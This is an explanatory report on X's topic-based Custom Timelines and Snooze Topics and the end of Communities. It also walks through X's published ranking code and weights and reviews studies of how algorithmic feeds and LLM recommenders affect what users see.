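Users choose which topics to pin and where to put the tabs, while X decides what each topic includes, which posts fit it and how to order them. A Formula 1 fan, for example, has no reported way to include or exclude Formula 2. Neither Biswas nor Business Today describes a way to correct a wrong label or to put the newest posts first.

Users have some indirect influence over the feeds, which change as they respond to posts. Biswas found that the feeds adapted surprisingly quickly, especially on niche interests. However, posts from strangers can dominate them because X prioritizes relevance over whom the user follows.

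Lists give users much more control. The user picks every account, and X doesn't filter the posts by topic. But someone has to find those accounts and keep the List up to date, and it leaves out good posts by anyone who isn't on it.

### Snoozing a topic

To snooze a topic, a subscriber opens For You and clicks the "For you" label at the top. A window then lists topics such as politics, sports and AI, each with a switch. Turning on a switch keeps that topic out of For You for 24 hours. The subscriber has to open For You first because clicking the "Following" label opens a different menu, according to Roboin Blog's guide to the feature.

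Muting a word hides posts that contain it. Snoozing a topic should also hide posts that imply the topic without naming it, if X uses Grok's topic labels for snoozing too. Bier didn't mention Grok in the two-sentence announcement of Snooze Topics, but X probably wouldn't build a second system to sort the same posts.

Roboin Blog describes snoozing both as reducing posts on a topic and as no longer showing them. "Reducing" is probably closer to what users will see, because mislabeled posts can still get through. A soccer fan who plans to watch a recorded match the next morning could snooze sports overnight, but a single mislabeled post might give away the score.

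Because of the time limit, someone who never wants to see politics would have to snooze the topic again every day. The switches only turn topics down, although Bier promoted the tool as a way to "crank up or turn down the slop".

### Subscriptions and advertising

Custom Timelines were still available only to Premium subscribers at the end of August, according to OpenTweet. The feeds can also include posts from free accounts.

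X also uses Grok to analyze posts for the free For You feed, so Biswas oversimplifies when he argues that X is splitting into a free version with traditional algorithms and a paid version with AI. With Custom Timelines, subscribers pay mainly for the ability to choose a topic.

Custom Timelines still include ads. Biswas found one in the second position of every feed. Business Today instead reports that X reserved "every second slot" for advertising, which would make half of each feed ads. Biswas's account is more credible because it comes from a test, and Business Today may have misread a statement about the second slot. Biswas doesn't say how many ads appeared further down.

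On its help pages, X promises middle-tier subscribers fewer ads in For You and Following, but it is unclear whether this applies to Custom Timelines. The feeds could attract advertisers because pinning a topic such as "Stocks & Economy" shows what a user is interested in. Biswas expects the ads to start feeling like recommendations. Neither report says that X chooses ads by pinned topic.

### The end of Communities

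Within about a day of announcing Custom Timelines, Bier announced that X would close Communities, the public groups Twitter had introduced in 2021. Members posted to a shared feed, and administrators could set rules and approve new members.

X had recently been promoting Communities. In March 2024, the company reported that time spent in them had grown 600 percent in a year and that users were writing 650,000 posts there a day, according to Social Media Today. By early April 2026, people could no longer create new groups, which led the Roboin developer to predict that Communities would close.

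Engadget's *X is shutting down its Communities feature* quotes Bier's reasons for the closure. He said that fewer than 0.4 percent of users used Communities, yet the groups contributed to 80 percent of spam reports, financial scams and malware on X. In some weeks they took up half the team's time. He also said the most active groups mostly recruited users for Kick, a livestreaming service, or organized people paid to spread video clips.

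Dina (2026), in *Bluesky launches group chats and pivots to communities as growth stalls*, puts X at 600 million users, so even 0.4 percent of them is 2.4 million people. Bier's figures may justify the closure on cost, but they don't show that ordinary members had little use for their groups.

X first planned to close Communities on May 6. After creators objected, it moved the date to May 30 and promised larger group chats as a replacement, raising the limit from 350 members to 500 and later to 1,000. Roboin Blog's *X Communities to be discontinued in May* (2026) suggests the chat app Discord as another option for groups that want to stay together.

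X did go ahead with closing Communities. Pearl (2026) wrote on June 10, in *Bluesky Will Soon Have a 'Communities' Feature, Sort of Like Subreddits*, that X had shut them down the month before, and a day later Dina also described them as closed. Neither gives the exact day, but both accounts are consistent with May 30.

Custom Timelines replace only part of what was lost. They can show a photographer new posts about photography, but they have no members or moderators, and a user can't start one for a particular town's camera club. A group chat keeps the members together but, as Engadget points out, it requires attention that a separate feed of posts doesn't.

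In September, X withdrew the separate XChat app it had launched in April (Hutchinson, 2026, *XChat disappears from app stores*). This probably didn't end the group chats, because X was moving functions into its main app and had already merged its old direct messages into XChat.

### Topic feeds on other services

Bier called Custom Timelines one of X's biggest changes. Social Media Today thought they looked very similar to topic feeds Twitter tried in 2019, which users could also swipe between. By 2026, two smaller rivals, Bluesky and Threads, had their own versions.

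| Service | Who names the topic | Who decides which posts belong |
|---|---|---|
| X | X, in a fixed list | X |
| Threads | The user, by searching for it | Threads |
| Bluesky | Anyone who builds a feed | The person who builds it |

On Threads, a user searches for a topic, opens a menu beside the search bar and chooses "Create new feed". The topic then appears as a tab next to For you and Following, according to a PC Mag report republished in APH Networks' *Threads Takes a Page From Bluesky, Rolls Out Topic-Based Custom Feeds*. Users can therefore follow a subject too small to be on X's list.

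Bluesky lets outsiders write the selection rule itself. When a user opens a custom feed, Bluesky gets a list of post addresses from the feed builder's server, then adds the text and author details. According to AT Protocol's *Custom Feeds*, the official guide for developers, the builder can choose any method, such as keywords, a language model or a fixed list of posts. Two people could build racing feeds, one with Formula 2 and one without, and readers could choose between them.

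Most people won't write software to do this. Some tools let users combine filters instead, but Wiggins found that updating filters by hand as interests changed was too much work, and so built a personal Bluesky feed meant to learn from use, as X's does. Bluesky has also introduced Attie, an app in which people describe the feed they want in ordinary words. *Bluesky leans into AI with Attie, an app for building custom feeds* argues that letting non-programmers make their own feeds matters more than the AI.

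Topic Feeds' *Filtered feeds* offers versions of Bluesky's Discover and For You feeds without chosen topics or tones. X's Snooze Topics filters only by topic, so it can't remove angry posts about sports and keep the cheerful ones.

Bluesky and Threads are also developing the kind of groups X gave up. In June, Bluesky announced that it would launch public, invite-only and private communities later in 2026. Threads already had communities, and on December 1 it began letting users nominate new topics for them, according to *Threads expands communities features* (Hutchinson, 2026).

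### Early reactions and the May announcement

There is little evidence of what users thought of Custom Timelines. Biswas found them compelling and "almost too good at understanding intent", but this is one reviewer's impression, without a count of off-topic posts. The most popular reader comments on MacRumors' report were about X's name and ownership. One reader had no interest in any algorithmic timeline and preferred the newest posts from followed accounts.

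Biswas also worried that such well-matched feeds would narrow what people see and leave less room for accidental discoveries. Social Media Today hoped the feeds would instead lead people out of their usual bubbles. Either could happen, depending on what a user pins. A football fan who adds science will probably see more variety, while one who replaces For You with a football feed will see less.

On May 20, Grok's account on X announced "new ways to Grok your timeline". Basenor's *Grok Adds New Ways to Interact With Your X Timeline* describes Custom Timelines as the centerpiece, although X had launched them a month earlier. It also says users can build a feed around particular accounts or themes. This is probably a mistake, because the other descriptions say users choose from X's topics, and Basenor bases its account on a single brief post. It is unclear what else was new in May.

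### The slider prototype

In June 2026, OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy wrote that X felt more aggressive and more like Reddit than ever, and that its algorithm encouraged this. Musk replied, "We need a complete overhaul of the algorithm". Karpathy later deleted his post.

Bier agreed with part of the criticism, saying that X was showing fewer posts from friends of friends and needed to preserve long-term relationships between users as well as give them things to read. Custom Timelines do little about this, since they select posts by topic and often show posts from strangers. The Roboin developer, who reports the exchange in Roboin Blog's *Musk and Bier say X needs to rethink its recommendation algorithm*, already relies on Lists to keep up with friends because For You rarely shows their posts.

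Another user suggested sliders for adjusting the feed. Bier answered on June 25 that X had "prototyped a million versions of sliders, prompts, etc." and shared a video of one. In the video, a user types a request to Grok, which turns it into sliders for topics such as AI, science, gaming and sports. Each slider shows the topic's share of the feed as a percentage, which the user can change.

Bier gave three reasons for hesitating:

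- It is unclear whether people can express what they want from a feed through switches.
- Even if they could, X might not be able to turn those preferences into a matching feed.
- X would have to decide whether to show news of an earthquake or a terrorist attack to someone who had opted out of news and politics.

A screenshot of the prototype illustrates the first problem. It shows the request "More funny content, less politics". A slider can reduce politics, but humor isn't a topic, since a funny post can be about anything. Typed requests can express such wishes better than sliders, so this objection is weaker against a design that keeps the user's words instead of reducing them to percentages.

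X would still need labels for humor as well as for topics, and people disagree about what is funny. Percentages are also difficult, because a post about AI in video games could count toward AI, gaming or both. But an inexact control can still be useful. YouTube already lets users create a custom home feed with a prompt, and Google's *Create & manage your custom feed on YouTube Home* explains that some videos may stay the same while others change. Google is still monitoring the effect on views, watch time and revenue.

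The third problem is one of policy, and it already exists with Snooze Topics. Someone who snoozes politics could miss early news of an attack, and neither Bier's announcement nor Roboin Blog's guide mentions an exception for emergencies. X could handle emergencies separately and tell users that some warnings will appear regardless of their settings. It would still have to decide what counts as an emergency, which could be hard because many political posts claim to be about one.

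Bier said that Custom Timelines and Snooze Topics help "power users", the people who use X most heavily. In his reply, he presented the sliders as a prototype, and it remains uncertain whether X had released them or the typed requests to the public by December 2026.

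## How Grok-based models label and rank posts

X's published code is the most detailed account of how the company labels and ranks posts. It covers the For You feed, where a post goes through five steps. First, Grox labels the post by topic, quality and safety. Thunder or Phoenix then retrieves it as a candidate for a particular user. Filters remove candidates the user shouldn't see, and Phoenix predicts how the user would react to the rest. Finally, a weighted sum of those predictions determines the order.

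### Three releases of code

Twitter published part of an earlier ranking system in 2023. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* described this as the first time a major social media platform had released its formula for predicted engagement. X has since replaced much of that system, and in 2026 it made three large releases of the new code.

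The January 20 release showed the main steps. codepointer, in *[x-algorithm] How X Decides What 550 Million Users See*, explains them but has to illustrate the scoring with invented weights. On May 15 X added Grox, more sources of posts and a small trained version of Phoenix that outsiders can run. The README (introductory file) for that release, *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026), gives the scoring formula but not the weights.

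X published the weights on August 13, along with the rules that limit a post's visibility and the code for training and running Phoenix. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) describes the release for the Russian site SecurityLab. The release made the public codebase about 10 to 15 times larger, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, told TechCrunch that people would be "fairly shocked" by what X was releasing.

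Most of the detailed explanations come from bloggers, at least two of whom used AI to read the code. The bloggers agree with each other and with the README on the main steps, but details that only one of them reports are less certain.

### How Grox labels a post

The Formula 1 post from the earlier example mentions soft tires and a safety car but never names the sport. Before X ranks the post, Grox sends it to Grok with a prompt and turns the answer into data that X's other systems can use. *X For You Feed Algorithm* (nisalrenuja, 2026), a blog article with the same title as the README, shows this sequence in the code for a spam check. Other parts of Grox look for policy violations, assign topic categories, and analyze pictures and video.

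Aras found that one check returns a quality score, a description, tags, topic categories and a "slop score", presumably for low-quality, mass-produced posts. Another uses the surrounding conversation to score replies from 0 to 3. Ideally, Grok would put the racing post in a category such as motorsport, but whether it does depends partly on the prompt, which X has not published.

The May code doesn't show everything X does with these labels. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick's December thread on the latest code, reports that X uses Grok to label posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks. X's description of the label for replies reads, "Predicted replies are not counted when ranking this post in the Home timeline." Mick thinks the rule is probably active but can't confirm it, because one of the switches that control it isn't in the public code.

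### Two models with Grok in their description

X uses two different kinds of model to label and rank posts, though it describes both tasks as Grok's work. For labeling, Grox uses Grok as a language model, which takes a post as input and generates a text answer. Phoenix, used for ranking, predicts reactions to posts with an architecture taken from Grok-1, an earlier language model whose code xAI released.

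That architecture is a transformer, a neural network that processes a sequence and lets each item draw information from others. Phoenix's sequence contains the user, up to 128 of the user's past interactions, and the candidate posts, whereas a language model's contains pieces of words. Phoenix estimates how likely the user is to take actions such as liking, replying to or reporting each candidate, but it can't write text or explain why it ranked a post highly.

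In 2025, Musk promised that Grok would "literally read every post" to match users with content, Social Media Today reported. In the published code, Grox reads the posts. nisalrenuja's list of Phoenix's inputs includes post and author identities, past actions and viewing times, but not the text of posts. Phoenix can probably show the racing post to a racing fan without information that it is about racing, because people with similar histories reacted to the same author.

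### Finding candidates

If the user follows the racing post's author, Thunder finds the post by looking up the accounts the user follows. It keeps recent posts in memory, sorted by author. In the January code it held the last 48 hours of posts, according to codepointer.

Finding good posts by strangers is harder because X has to search a much larger collection. Phoenix does this with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that each represent something, such as a user or a post. Training adjusts the numbers so that a user's embedding is similar to the embeddings of posts the user is likely to react to. The small Phoenix model that X released uses 256 numbers per embedding, but two are enough to show how the comparison works.

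Suppose a user's embedding is (0.8, 0.6), a racing post's is (0.6, 0.8) and a knitting post's is (−0.6, 0.8). To compare the user with a post, Phoenix multiplies the first numbers together, multiplies the second numbers together, and adds the results. This is the dot product:

- Racing post: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96
- Knitting post: 0.8 × (−0.6) + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0

Phoenix would retrieve the racing post first. It scales each embedding so that the squares of its numbers add up to 1. This makes 1 the highest possible result and keeps a post from ranking first merely because its numbers are large. The individual numbers don't have to correspond to anything a person could name, such as an interest in sports.

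One part of the network converts the user's features and history into an embedding, and another does the same for a post and its author. This design, called a two-tower model, saves a lot of computation because X can calculate the embeddings for millions of posts in advance and only has to produce the user's embedding when they open the app.

On the post's side, Phoenix starts from embeddings that it looks up by the identity of the post and its author. This is a weakness with brand-new posts, which have no reactions to learn from. Phoenix presumably has to rely more on the author at first, which would put unknown authors at a disadvantage.

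The August release added SimClusters, another way to find strangers' posts. *X just open sourced its algorithm*, by helloai, had listed SimClusters as part of Twitter's older system, so X did not replace all of that system with Phoenix.

### Removing posts

Thunder, Phoenix and the other sources together supply a few thousand candidates. X removes duplicates, the user's own posts, posts the user has already seen, posts from blocked or muted accounts, posts containing muted words, and subscriber-only posts the user can't open.

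X also filters out old posts, but the cutoff is less clear. Antipov puts it at 48 hours. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's walkthrough of the August code, says a single 48-hour limit is too broad a description because the code sets different limits for different sources. That is consistent with the Phoenix code nisalrenuja examined, which measures the age of posts in hourly steps up to 80 hours.

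After ranking, X selects the 50 highest-scoring posts but shows only 35, which leaves spares for any it has to drop. A final safety check can allow a post, hide it behind a warning or remove it. X also keeps only the highest-scoring post from each conversation.

X applies 26 more checks to a post when the reader doesn't follow its author, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*. These include spam checks designed to catch as much spam as possible, even if they flag more legitimate posts. A post can therefore reach the author's followers but never appear in a stranger's feed. This matters for translated posts because most foreign posts in For You come from accounts the reader doesn't follow.

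### Why posts don't affect each other's predictions

Phoenix processes many candidates at once, but X blocks the connections between them, so each candidate can draw only on the user's information and on itself. An ordinary transformer would let candidates draw information from each other, and the racing post might then get a higher prediction next to a dull post than next to a good one.

The prediction for a post and user therefore doesn't depend on which other posts are in the same batch, so X can reuse it. After scoring a feed, X stores up to 750 candidates for three minutes. If the user refreshes within that time and at least 500 candidates are available, X can skip most of the retrieval and prediction. This is one reason a refreshed feed can look much like the last one.

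Phoenix can't detect repetition, so ten nearly identical posts about the same crash could all get high predictions, although few people would want to read all ten. X has to deal with this after scoring.

### The scoring formula

For each candidate, X multiplies the predicted probability of every action by a weight and adds the results:

Score = Σ (weight × predicted probability)

The symbol Σ means "add up over all the actions". The January code had 18 probabilities and a predicted viewing time. The May code had 22 predictions, and *A Like Is Worth 0.5* counts about sixty in August, though many of these may have little or no effect on the score.

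These were some of the main weights in August:

| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Copying the post's link to share it | 20 |
| Replying, quoting or sending by direct message | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Reposting | 1 |
| Liking | 0.5 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| Choosing "Not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

Antipov and Foreground Digital (2026), in *X published the real rules of reach*, give the same figures, and Social Media Today gives them with some rounding. They all use the same published settings, so their agreement makes a copying error unlikely but can't show what settings X's servers were using.

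The settings have also changed since then. According to Mick, by December the weight for a like had risen to 0.708 and the weight for "Not interested" had fallen from −43.2 to −55.72, while the weight for a report was still −234.

An example with invented probabilities shows how the formula works. It uses the August weights and sets the probability of every other action to zero.

| Action | Weight | Post A: probability | Post A: contribution | Post B: probability | Post B: contribution |
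|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.050 | 0.04 | 0.0200 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.01 | 0.050 | 0.02 | 0.1000 |
| Report | −234 | 0.0005 | −0.117 | 0.0001 | −0.0234 |
| Total | | | −0.017 | | 0.0966 |

Post B ranks higher, even though A is two and a half times as likely to get a like. If B comes from an account the user doesn't follow, X multiplies its score by 0.75, giving about 0.072, which is still higher than A's score. Without the small risk of a report, A would score 0.100 and narrowly beat B's 0.0966.

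X compresses negative scores such as A's into a narrow band just above zero, keeping them in the same order and below all other scores. The scores are useful only for ordering posts. As the Knight First Amendment Institute pointed out about the 2023 formula, a post with twice the score doesn't necessarily reach twice as many people.

### Why a report doesn't cancel 468 likes

Soon after the August release, people claimed that one report canceled out 468 likes, a figure that comes from dividing 234 by 0.5. X added an explanation to the code on August 14 to correct this. The formula uses the chance that a particular user will like or report the post, not the number of likes or reports the post has received.

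The weight for a report, −234, is large because reports are rare. X says the predicted probability of a report is, on average, more than a thousand times lower than that of a like. If it were exactly a thousand times lower, the report term would subtract a little less than half of what the like term adds, since 234 ÷ 1,000 is 0.234 and the weight of a like is 0.5. With a weight of −0.5, the risk of a report would hardly affect the order of posts.

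The weights for positive actions also partly reflect how often people take them. Few people copy a link, so that action needs a large weight to make a difference. Actual replies can raise a post's score only indirectly, by leading Phoenix to predict more replies from similar users. Social Media Today describes replies as worth around 5 points "per action", which could mislead creators, because ten replies don't add 50 points to a post's score.

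Citing X's comments in the code, Antipov writes that an actual report mainly affects recommendations to people who behave like the person who sent it, and only if that person saw the post in the home feed. A group that shares a link in a chat and reports the post together should therefore have little effect on its ranking. Mass reporting could still do harm, because X's moderators or safety systems could act on the reports.

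### Discounts and boosts set by hand

X claims in its README that it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". A feature is a piece of information that engineers prepare for a model, such as the number of likes a post got in its first hour. A heuristic is a rule of thumb, such as "show fewer posts by strangers". Musk had promised in 2025 to delete all heuristics within four to six weeks.

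The August code still has plenty of them. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* and Antipov describe several rules that change the score or the order:

| Posts affected | August rule |
|---|---|
| Posts by strangers, and replies and reposts by followed accounts | Score multiplied by 0.75 |
| More than one post by the same author | Second post multiplied by 0.625, third by 0.4375, and so on, but never by less than 0.25 |
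| Original posts when the author and reader follow each other | Weight of a predicted reply raised from 5 to 20 |
| New posts by small accounts | One post can move up to around position 15 or 16 |
| Very similar posts | Some give way to more varied ones near the top |

Phoenix could learn from people's reactions that they respond less to posts by strangers. X applies the 0.75 discount on top of whatever Phoenix has learned, so the discount reflects X's decision about what the feed should contain. The rule for repeated authors has a more technical purpose, since Phoenix scores each post without information about the others.

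The boost for mutual follows can change the order. If A's author and the reader followed each other, the reply part of A's score would rise from 0.05 to 0.20, bringing the total to 0.133. A would then rank above B with the same predictions. In 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, Bier, by then X's former head of product, calls this a "15x boost" for friends' posts. In the August code, X adds 15 to the normal weight of 5, which makes the weight four times as large, not 15 times.

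Engineers also appear to have tuned the weight for "Not interested" by hand. It went from −43.2 in August to −47.52 in late September and −52.272 in mid-October, growing in magnitude by exactly 10 percent each time. Phoenix is unlikely to have learned such round steps by itself, though engineers may well have based them on experiments.

The boost for small accounts also changed. In August it applied to posts less than a day old, with fewer than 1,000 views, from accounts with fewer than 1,000 followers. By December the follower limit was 50,000, and X showed boosted posts only to people who could read their language, according to Mick. The boost therefore doesn't help small accounts reach people who would need a translation, though other parts of the system may still recommend their posts to those people.

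The claim about features is closer to the truth. Phoenix learns mainly from a user's past reactions, and none of the walkthroughs describes anything like the hundreds of prepared signals in Twitter's old system. But engineers still chose to give it each post's age in hourly steps. Aras also found that the May code collects a guess at the user's gender, with a confidence score, for the Phoenix part of the feed. The code doesn't show how X uses the guess, so it may not affect the ranking.

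Some rules in the code are switched off, so a rule's presence there doesn't show that X applies it. One disabled rule would multiply the scores of strangers' posts by 0.00001 for new users, practically removing those posts from their feeds.

### Topics in the published code

Three parts of the May release deal with topics. X loads the topics a user follows before it builds the feed, draws some candidate posts from a source named "Phoenix topics", and uses Grox to assign topic categories to posts. In August, the settings included a "topic out-of-network factor" of 0.5, according to Foreground Digital. The name suggests that in some topic-based results, X halves the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, instead of multiplying them by the usual 0.75.

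These parts would suit Custom Timelines well, but it is only an inference that X uses them there. X could retrieve posts that Grox has put in the category a user pinned, then rank them with Phoenix. However, the README describes the code as the system behind For You, and neither it nor the walkthroughs mention Custom Timelines. The "followed topics" could also be interests that users chose elsewhere in the app.

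The README lists a filter for muted words but none for snoozed topics, although X had launched Snooze Topics three weeks before the May release. X may apply snoozes in a part of the system that the README doesn't describe.

### What X withheld

After the January release, John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, called the code a "redacted" version of X's algorithm. In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), Thickstun objects that such releases give people the impression that they could audit X with the code. The August release partly addressed this criticism by adding the weights and many of the safety rules, but important parts are still missing. *What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the August code, lists most of the gaps below.

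| Part of the system | What X has published | What X has withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Grox | Its checks and the fields they return | The prompts it sends to Grok |
| Phoenix | The design, the training code and a small trained model | The live model and its index of posts |
| User history | The kinds of actions Phoenix takes into account | How X assembles each user's history |
| Safety rules | The main groups of rules | Some of the cutoffs for how severe a violation must be |
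| Ads | How X places ads among posts | The auction that chooses the ads |

X published the weights in its scoring formula, such as 0.5 for a like. AI developers also use "weights" for the numbers a model learns in training, and X did not publish those for the live Phoenix model, which uses them to calculate the probabilities. An outsider who knows that a report counts for −234 still can't calculate a real post's score without Phoenix's estimate of how likely a report is.

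Coleman said that people could run some of the systems outside X, including the ranker. Outsiders could use them to study how the code works, for example by raising the weight of a reply and seeing how the order of a set of test posts changes. But the results would come from the small model or one trained on other data, so they wouldn't show what a user would have seen on X.

Grox's missing prompts are a similar problem. Outsiders can see that Grox returns a quality score, but not what X tells Grok to treat as quality. A prompt that favored original reporting could produce the same kind of score as one that favored jokes. X could also change the prompt without changing the visible code.

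X lets some users check how it has labeled their posts. Engadget's *X is testing a tool...* (Bell, 2026) reported the test on the day of the August release. The test began with a random group of accounts that were at least a year old and had posted at least 10 times in the past month. These users can download a file with totals for the labels that may have limited the visibility of their account or posts during that month. Because the file gives only totals, a user whose views suddenly fell can learn that X labeled some of their posts as spam, but not which ones.

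## What studies show about feeds ranked this way

X's published code shows how it ranks posts, but not how the ranking affects readers. The best experiment on those effects, run in 2023, found that the For You feed moved some users' political opinions to the right. X has since largely replaced the system it tested. Newer research covers a simulation of X's scoring formula, the 2025 version of the code, and language models other than Grok.

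### An experiment with the 2023 feed

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with active X users in the United States, whom the polling company YouGov recruited in July 2023. The researchers randomly assigned participants to For You or Following and paid them to stay on that feed for about seven weeks. At the time, Following still showed the newest posts first. In all, 4,965 people completed the final survey.

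About three quarters of the participants had been using For You before the experiment and the rest had been using Following, so the researchers could measure the effect of turning the algorithm on separately from that of turning it off. Turning it on changed several attitudes. The table covers the roughly 1,200 people who started on Following, and the differences come from unrounded figures.

| Outcome | Stayed on Following | Switched to For You | Difference in points |
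|---|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 5.2 |
| Policy priorities that matched Republicans' | 37.8% | 42.5% | 4.7 |
| Considered the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 5.5 |
| Expressed anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 7.4 |

The direction of these changes is more certain than their size. For the question about Trump, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.8 to 10.2 points, so the true effect could be very small or nearly twice the estimate. The changes seem to come mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly moved. Party identification and hostility toward the other party did not change measurably.

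Turning the algorithm off had no significant effect on political attitudes, which Gauthier and colleagues attribute to the accounts people follow. Participants who switched to For You became more likely to follow conservative activists, and someone who follows an activist keeps seeing their posts after returning to Following. This may also explain why a 2020 experiment on Facebook and Instagram, which only turned the algorithm off, found no effect on attitudes.

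A browser extension recorded what some participants saw, or would have seen, in each feed. Conservative posts made up 17.1 percent of For You and 14.6 percent of Following, while the share of liberal posts differed by one percentage point. The feeds differed more in who was posting. News organizations accounted for 11.3 percent of posts in For You and 26.7 percent in Following, while political activists accounted for 27.3 percent in For You and 21.5 percent in Following.

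One weakness of this explanation is that participants had picked their original feed themselves, and people who deliberately chose Following may react differently to an algorithm. The researchers adjusted for factors such as age and education but could not rule out differences in personality. They also relied mostly on participants' own reports that they had stayed on the assigned feed.

How much of this applies to X in 2026 is uncertain. Phoenix has replaced the 2023 ranking model. X now uses AI to sort Following too, so repeating the experiment would require a way to restore the newest-first order. The effect that came through the accounts people followed seems more likely to have lasted, because For You still shows people posts from accounts they don't follow but may decide to.

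### How a language model can favor some authors

A language model can give some groups of authors more visibility even without information about who they are. *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 10,000 Twitter and X posts by 1,000 people who had reported their age, politics and other characteristics in a survey. GPT-4o Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash repeatedly chose 10 posts from sets of 100. The researchers varied the instructions and how much information the models received about each post and its author.

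The results for age show how the inequality arises:

1. A model receives only the text of 100 posts and an instruction to rank them.
2. It prefers posts about news and social issues. With a neutral instruction, these were 27.6 percentage points more common among the chosen posts than among the rest.
3. Older people write more of these posts. They made up 48.7 percent of posts by authors aged 65 and over, but 15.3 percent of posts by those aged 18 to 24.
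4. The model therefore chooses more posts by older people. On average, the share written by authors aged 65 and over was 3.5 points higher among the chosen posts than among the rest.

The models were also more likely to select longer, more negative and more opinionated posts. Authors on the left and right gained visibility, while centrists lost 4.9 points. All three models underrepresented Black authors, by 1.6 to 2.7 points. When the researchers accounted for differences in topic, length and tone, the typical link between a demographic group and selection shrank by about a third, but most links remained.

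Showing the models likes and follower counts generally widened the gaps, because popular authors gained even more visibility. Also showing them the authors' demographic details changed little. The wording of the instruction mattered much more. When asked to find controversial posts, the models favored older authors by 11.5 points, but when asked to find popular ones, they slightly favored younger authors. X's unpublished prompts for Grok therefore matter more, since a small change in what X asks for could change whose posts do well.

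The same process could affect Custom Timelines, but probably less strongly. The models in the study selected posts themselves, whereas in X's published code Grok labels posts and Phoenix ranks them. Limiting a feed to one topic also removes much of the advantage news has. In a Formula 1 feed, a model can't rank politics above racing if Grok has labeled the posts correctly.

Grok could still label racing posts that use "Formula 1" and drivers' full names more easily than posts that use nicknames and inside jokes. If younger fans use more nicknames, the feed could leave out more of their posts. If X used Grok's quality score to select posts for the feed, any preference in that score for long or opinionated posts would also affect what appears. Phoenix could add to any existing inequality because it learns from past reactions.

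Pagan and colleagues did not test Grok, and their models had no information about individual readers. A personalized feed might narrow some of these gaps by showing young readers more posts by young authors, or it might widen them.

### Misinformation and the scoring formula

X adds up the predicted reactions to a post, so many likes can make up for a lack of replies. With the August 2026 weights, raising the chance of a like by ten percentage points adds as much to the post's score as raising the chance of a reply by one point. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, argue that this helps misinformation, because people tend to like and repost it without writing anything.

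The researchers started with about 40 million posts about the 2024 US election. They could judge credibility only for the 2.2 percent that linked to a news site on their lists of reliable and unreliable sources. Among posts with the same total engagement, 33 percent of the replies, reposts and quotes on low-credibility posts were replies, compared with 46.4 percent on high-credibility posts.

Li and Gao then rebuilt the 2023 ranking system as a simulation and ran it on 5,000 of these posts, half from each group. They compared the normal formula with several alternatives. The most effective one multiplies a post's score by a number between 0 and 1:

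New score = score × σ((R − θ) / s)

R is the part of the score that comes from predicted replies and quotes, and θ is a threshold that the platform sets. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and s controls how sharply the result changes near the threshold. A post loses most of its score when R is far below θ and almost none when R is far above it. At the stricter settings, this adjustment reduced low-credibility posts' share of total exposure by about 8 percent.

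Changing the weights worked much less well than the threshold. Of 2,083 combinations, 74.3 percent made the gap in exposure worse for credible posts, and none achieved 80 percent of the threshold's improvement. Li and Gao also tried the 2026 weights, which cut the value of a reply from 13.5 to 5 and gave quotes the same value. The estimated change in the gap was 0.8, with a standard error of 0.71, so the true change may well be zero. The order of posts hardly changed.

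The study tested some 2026 weights in a rebuilt 2023 system, not X as it ran in 2026. The simulation predicts only likes, replies, reposts and quotes. It leaves out link copying and reports, which have much larger weights and could affect misinformation. Li and Gao also tried a transformer, the type of network Phoenix uses, and the threshold still narrowed the gap.

The simulation also gives posts exposure in proportion to their scores, although X uses scores only to order them. Even so, the share of exposure that low-credibility posts received in the simulation (22.1 percent) was close to their share of actual views in a set of 18,884 posts (20.6 percent).

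Even the study's title overstates its evidence. On average, low-credibility posts in that set received only about a third as many views as high-credibility ones. The simulation suggests that they would have received fewer still under a rule that required replies, which is a narrower claim than that misinformation spreads faster. Replies aren't necessarily thoughtful, either, since many of the insults that French and Japanese users exchanged in October were replies.

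### An audit of the 2025 code

Bekavac and Mayer (2026), of the University of St. Gallen, studied how much an outsider can learn from X's code. They examined the September 2025 version, which has about 615,000 lines. Starting from the finished For You feed, they traced each decision back through the code until they found its source or reached something X had not published.

They found 13 such dead ends in the parts that build the feed. Among other things, X had withheld the ranking models, the values of 30 scoring weights, and Grok's prompts and label definitions. They also found 36 references to missing settings in old code that the 2025 feed no longer used. A less careful auditor could have mistaken these for withheld parts of the current system.

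One of Grok's labels marked a post's political leaning, with values such as left, right and neutral. According to a comment in the code, the label does not affect recommendations, and Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release that contradicts this. However, the code can record how many posts with each label each user receives. This logging is off by default, and outsiders can't see whether X turned it on.

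The audit does not cover the rewritten code that X began publishing in January 2026. X has since released the scoring weights, but not Grok's prompts or the live ranking model.

### The dispute over hidden bias

Gregor Wiedemann of the Leibniz Institute for Media Research in Hamburg argues in *Code of X’s Algorithm Published* (January 2026) that the new code could hide bias better than the old code did. He says that earlier versions revealed preferences for Musk's posts and for Republicans. In the new system, any such preference would be inside the trained model.

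According to Wiedemann, the model learns that posts with many reactions are likely to interest other people. Populist and right-wing accounts get a disproportionate number of reactions through insults, disinformation and emotional language. The model then recommends more posts like theirs, without Musk having to ask a programmer to favor the right.

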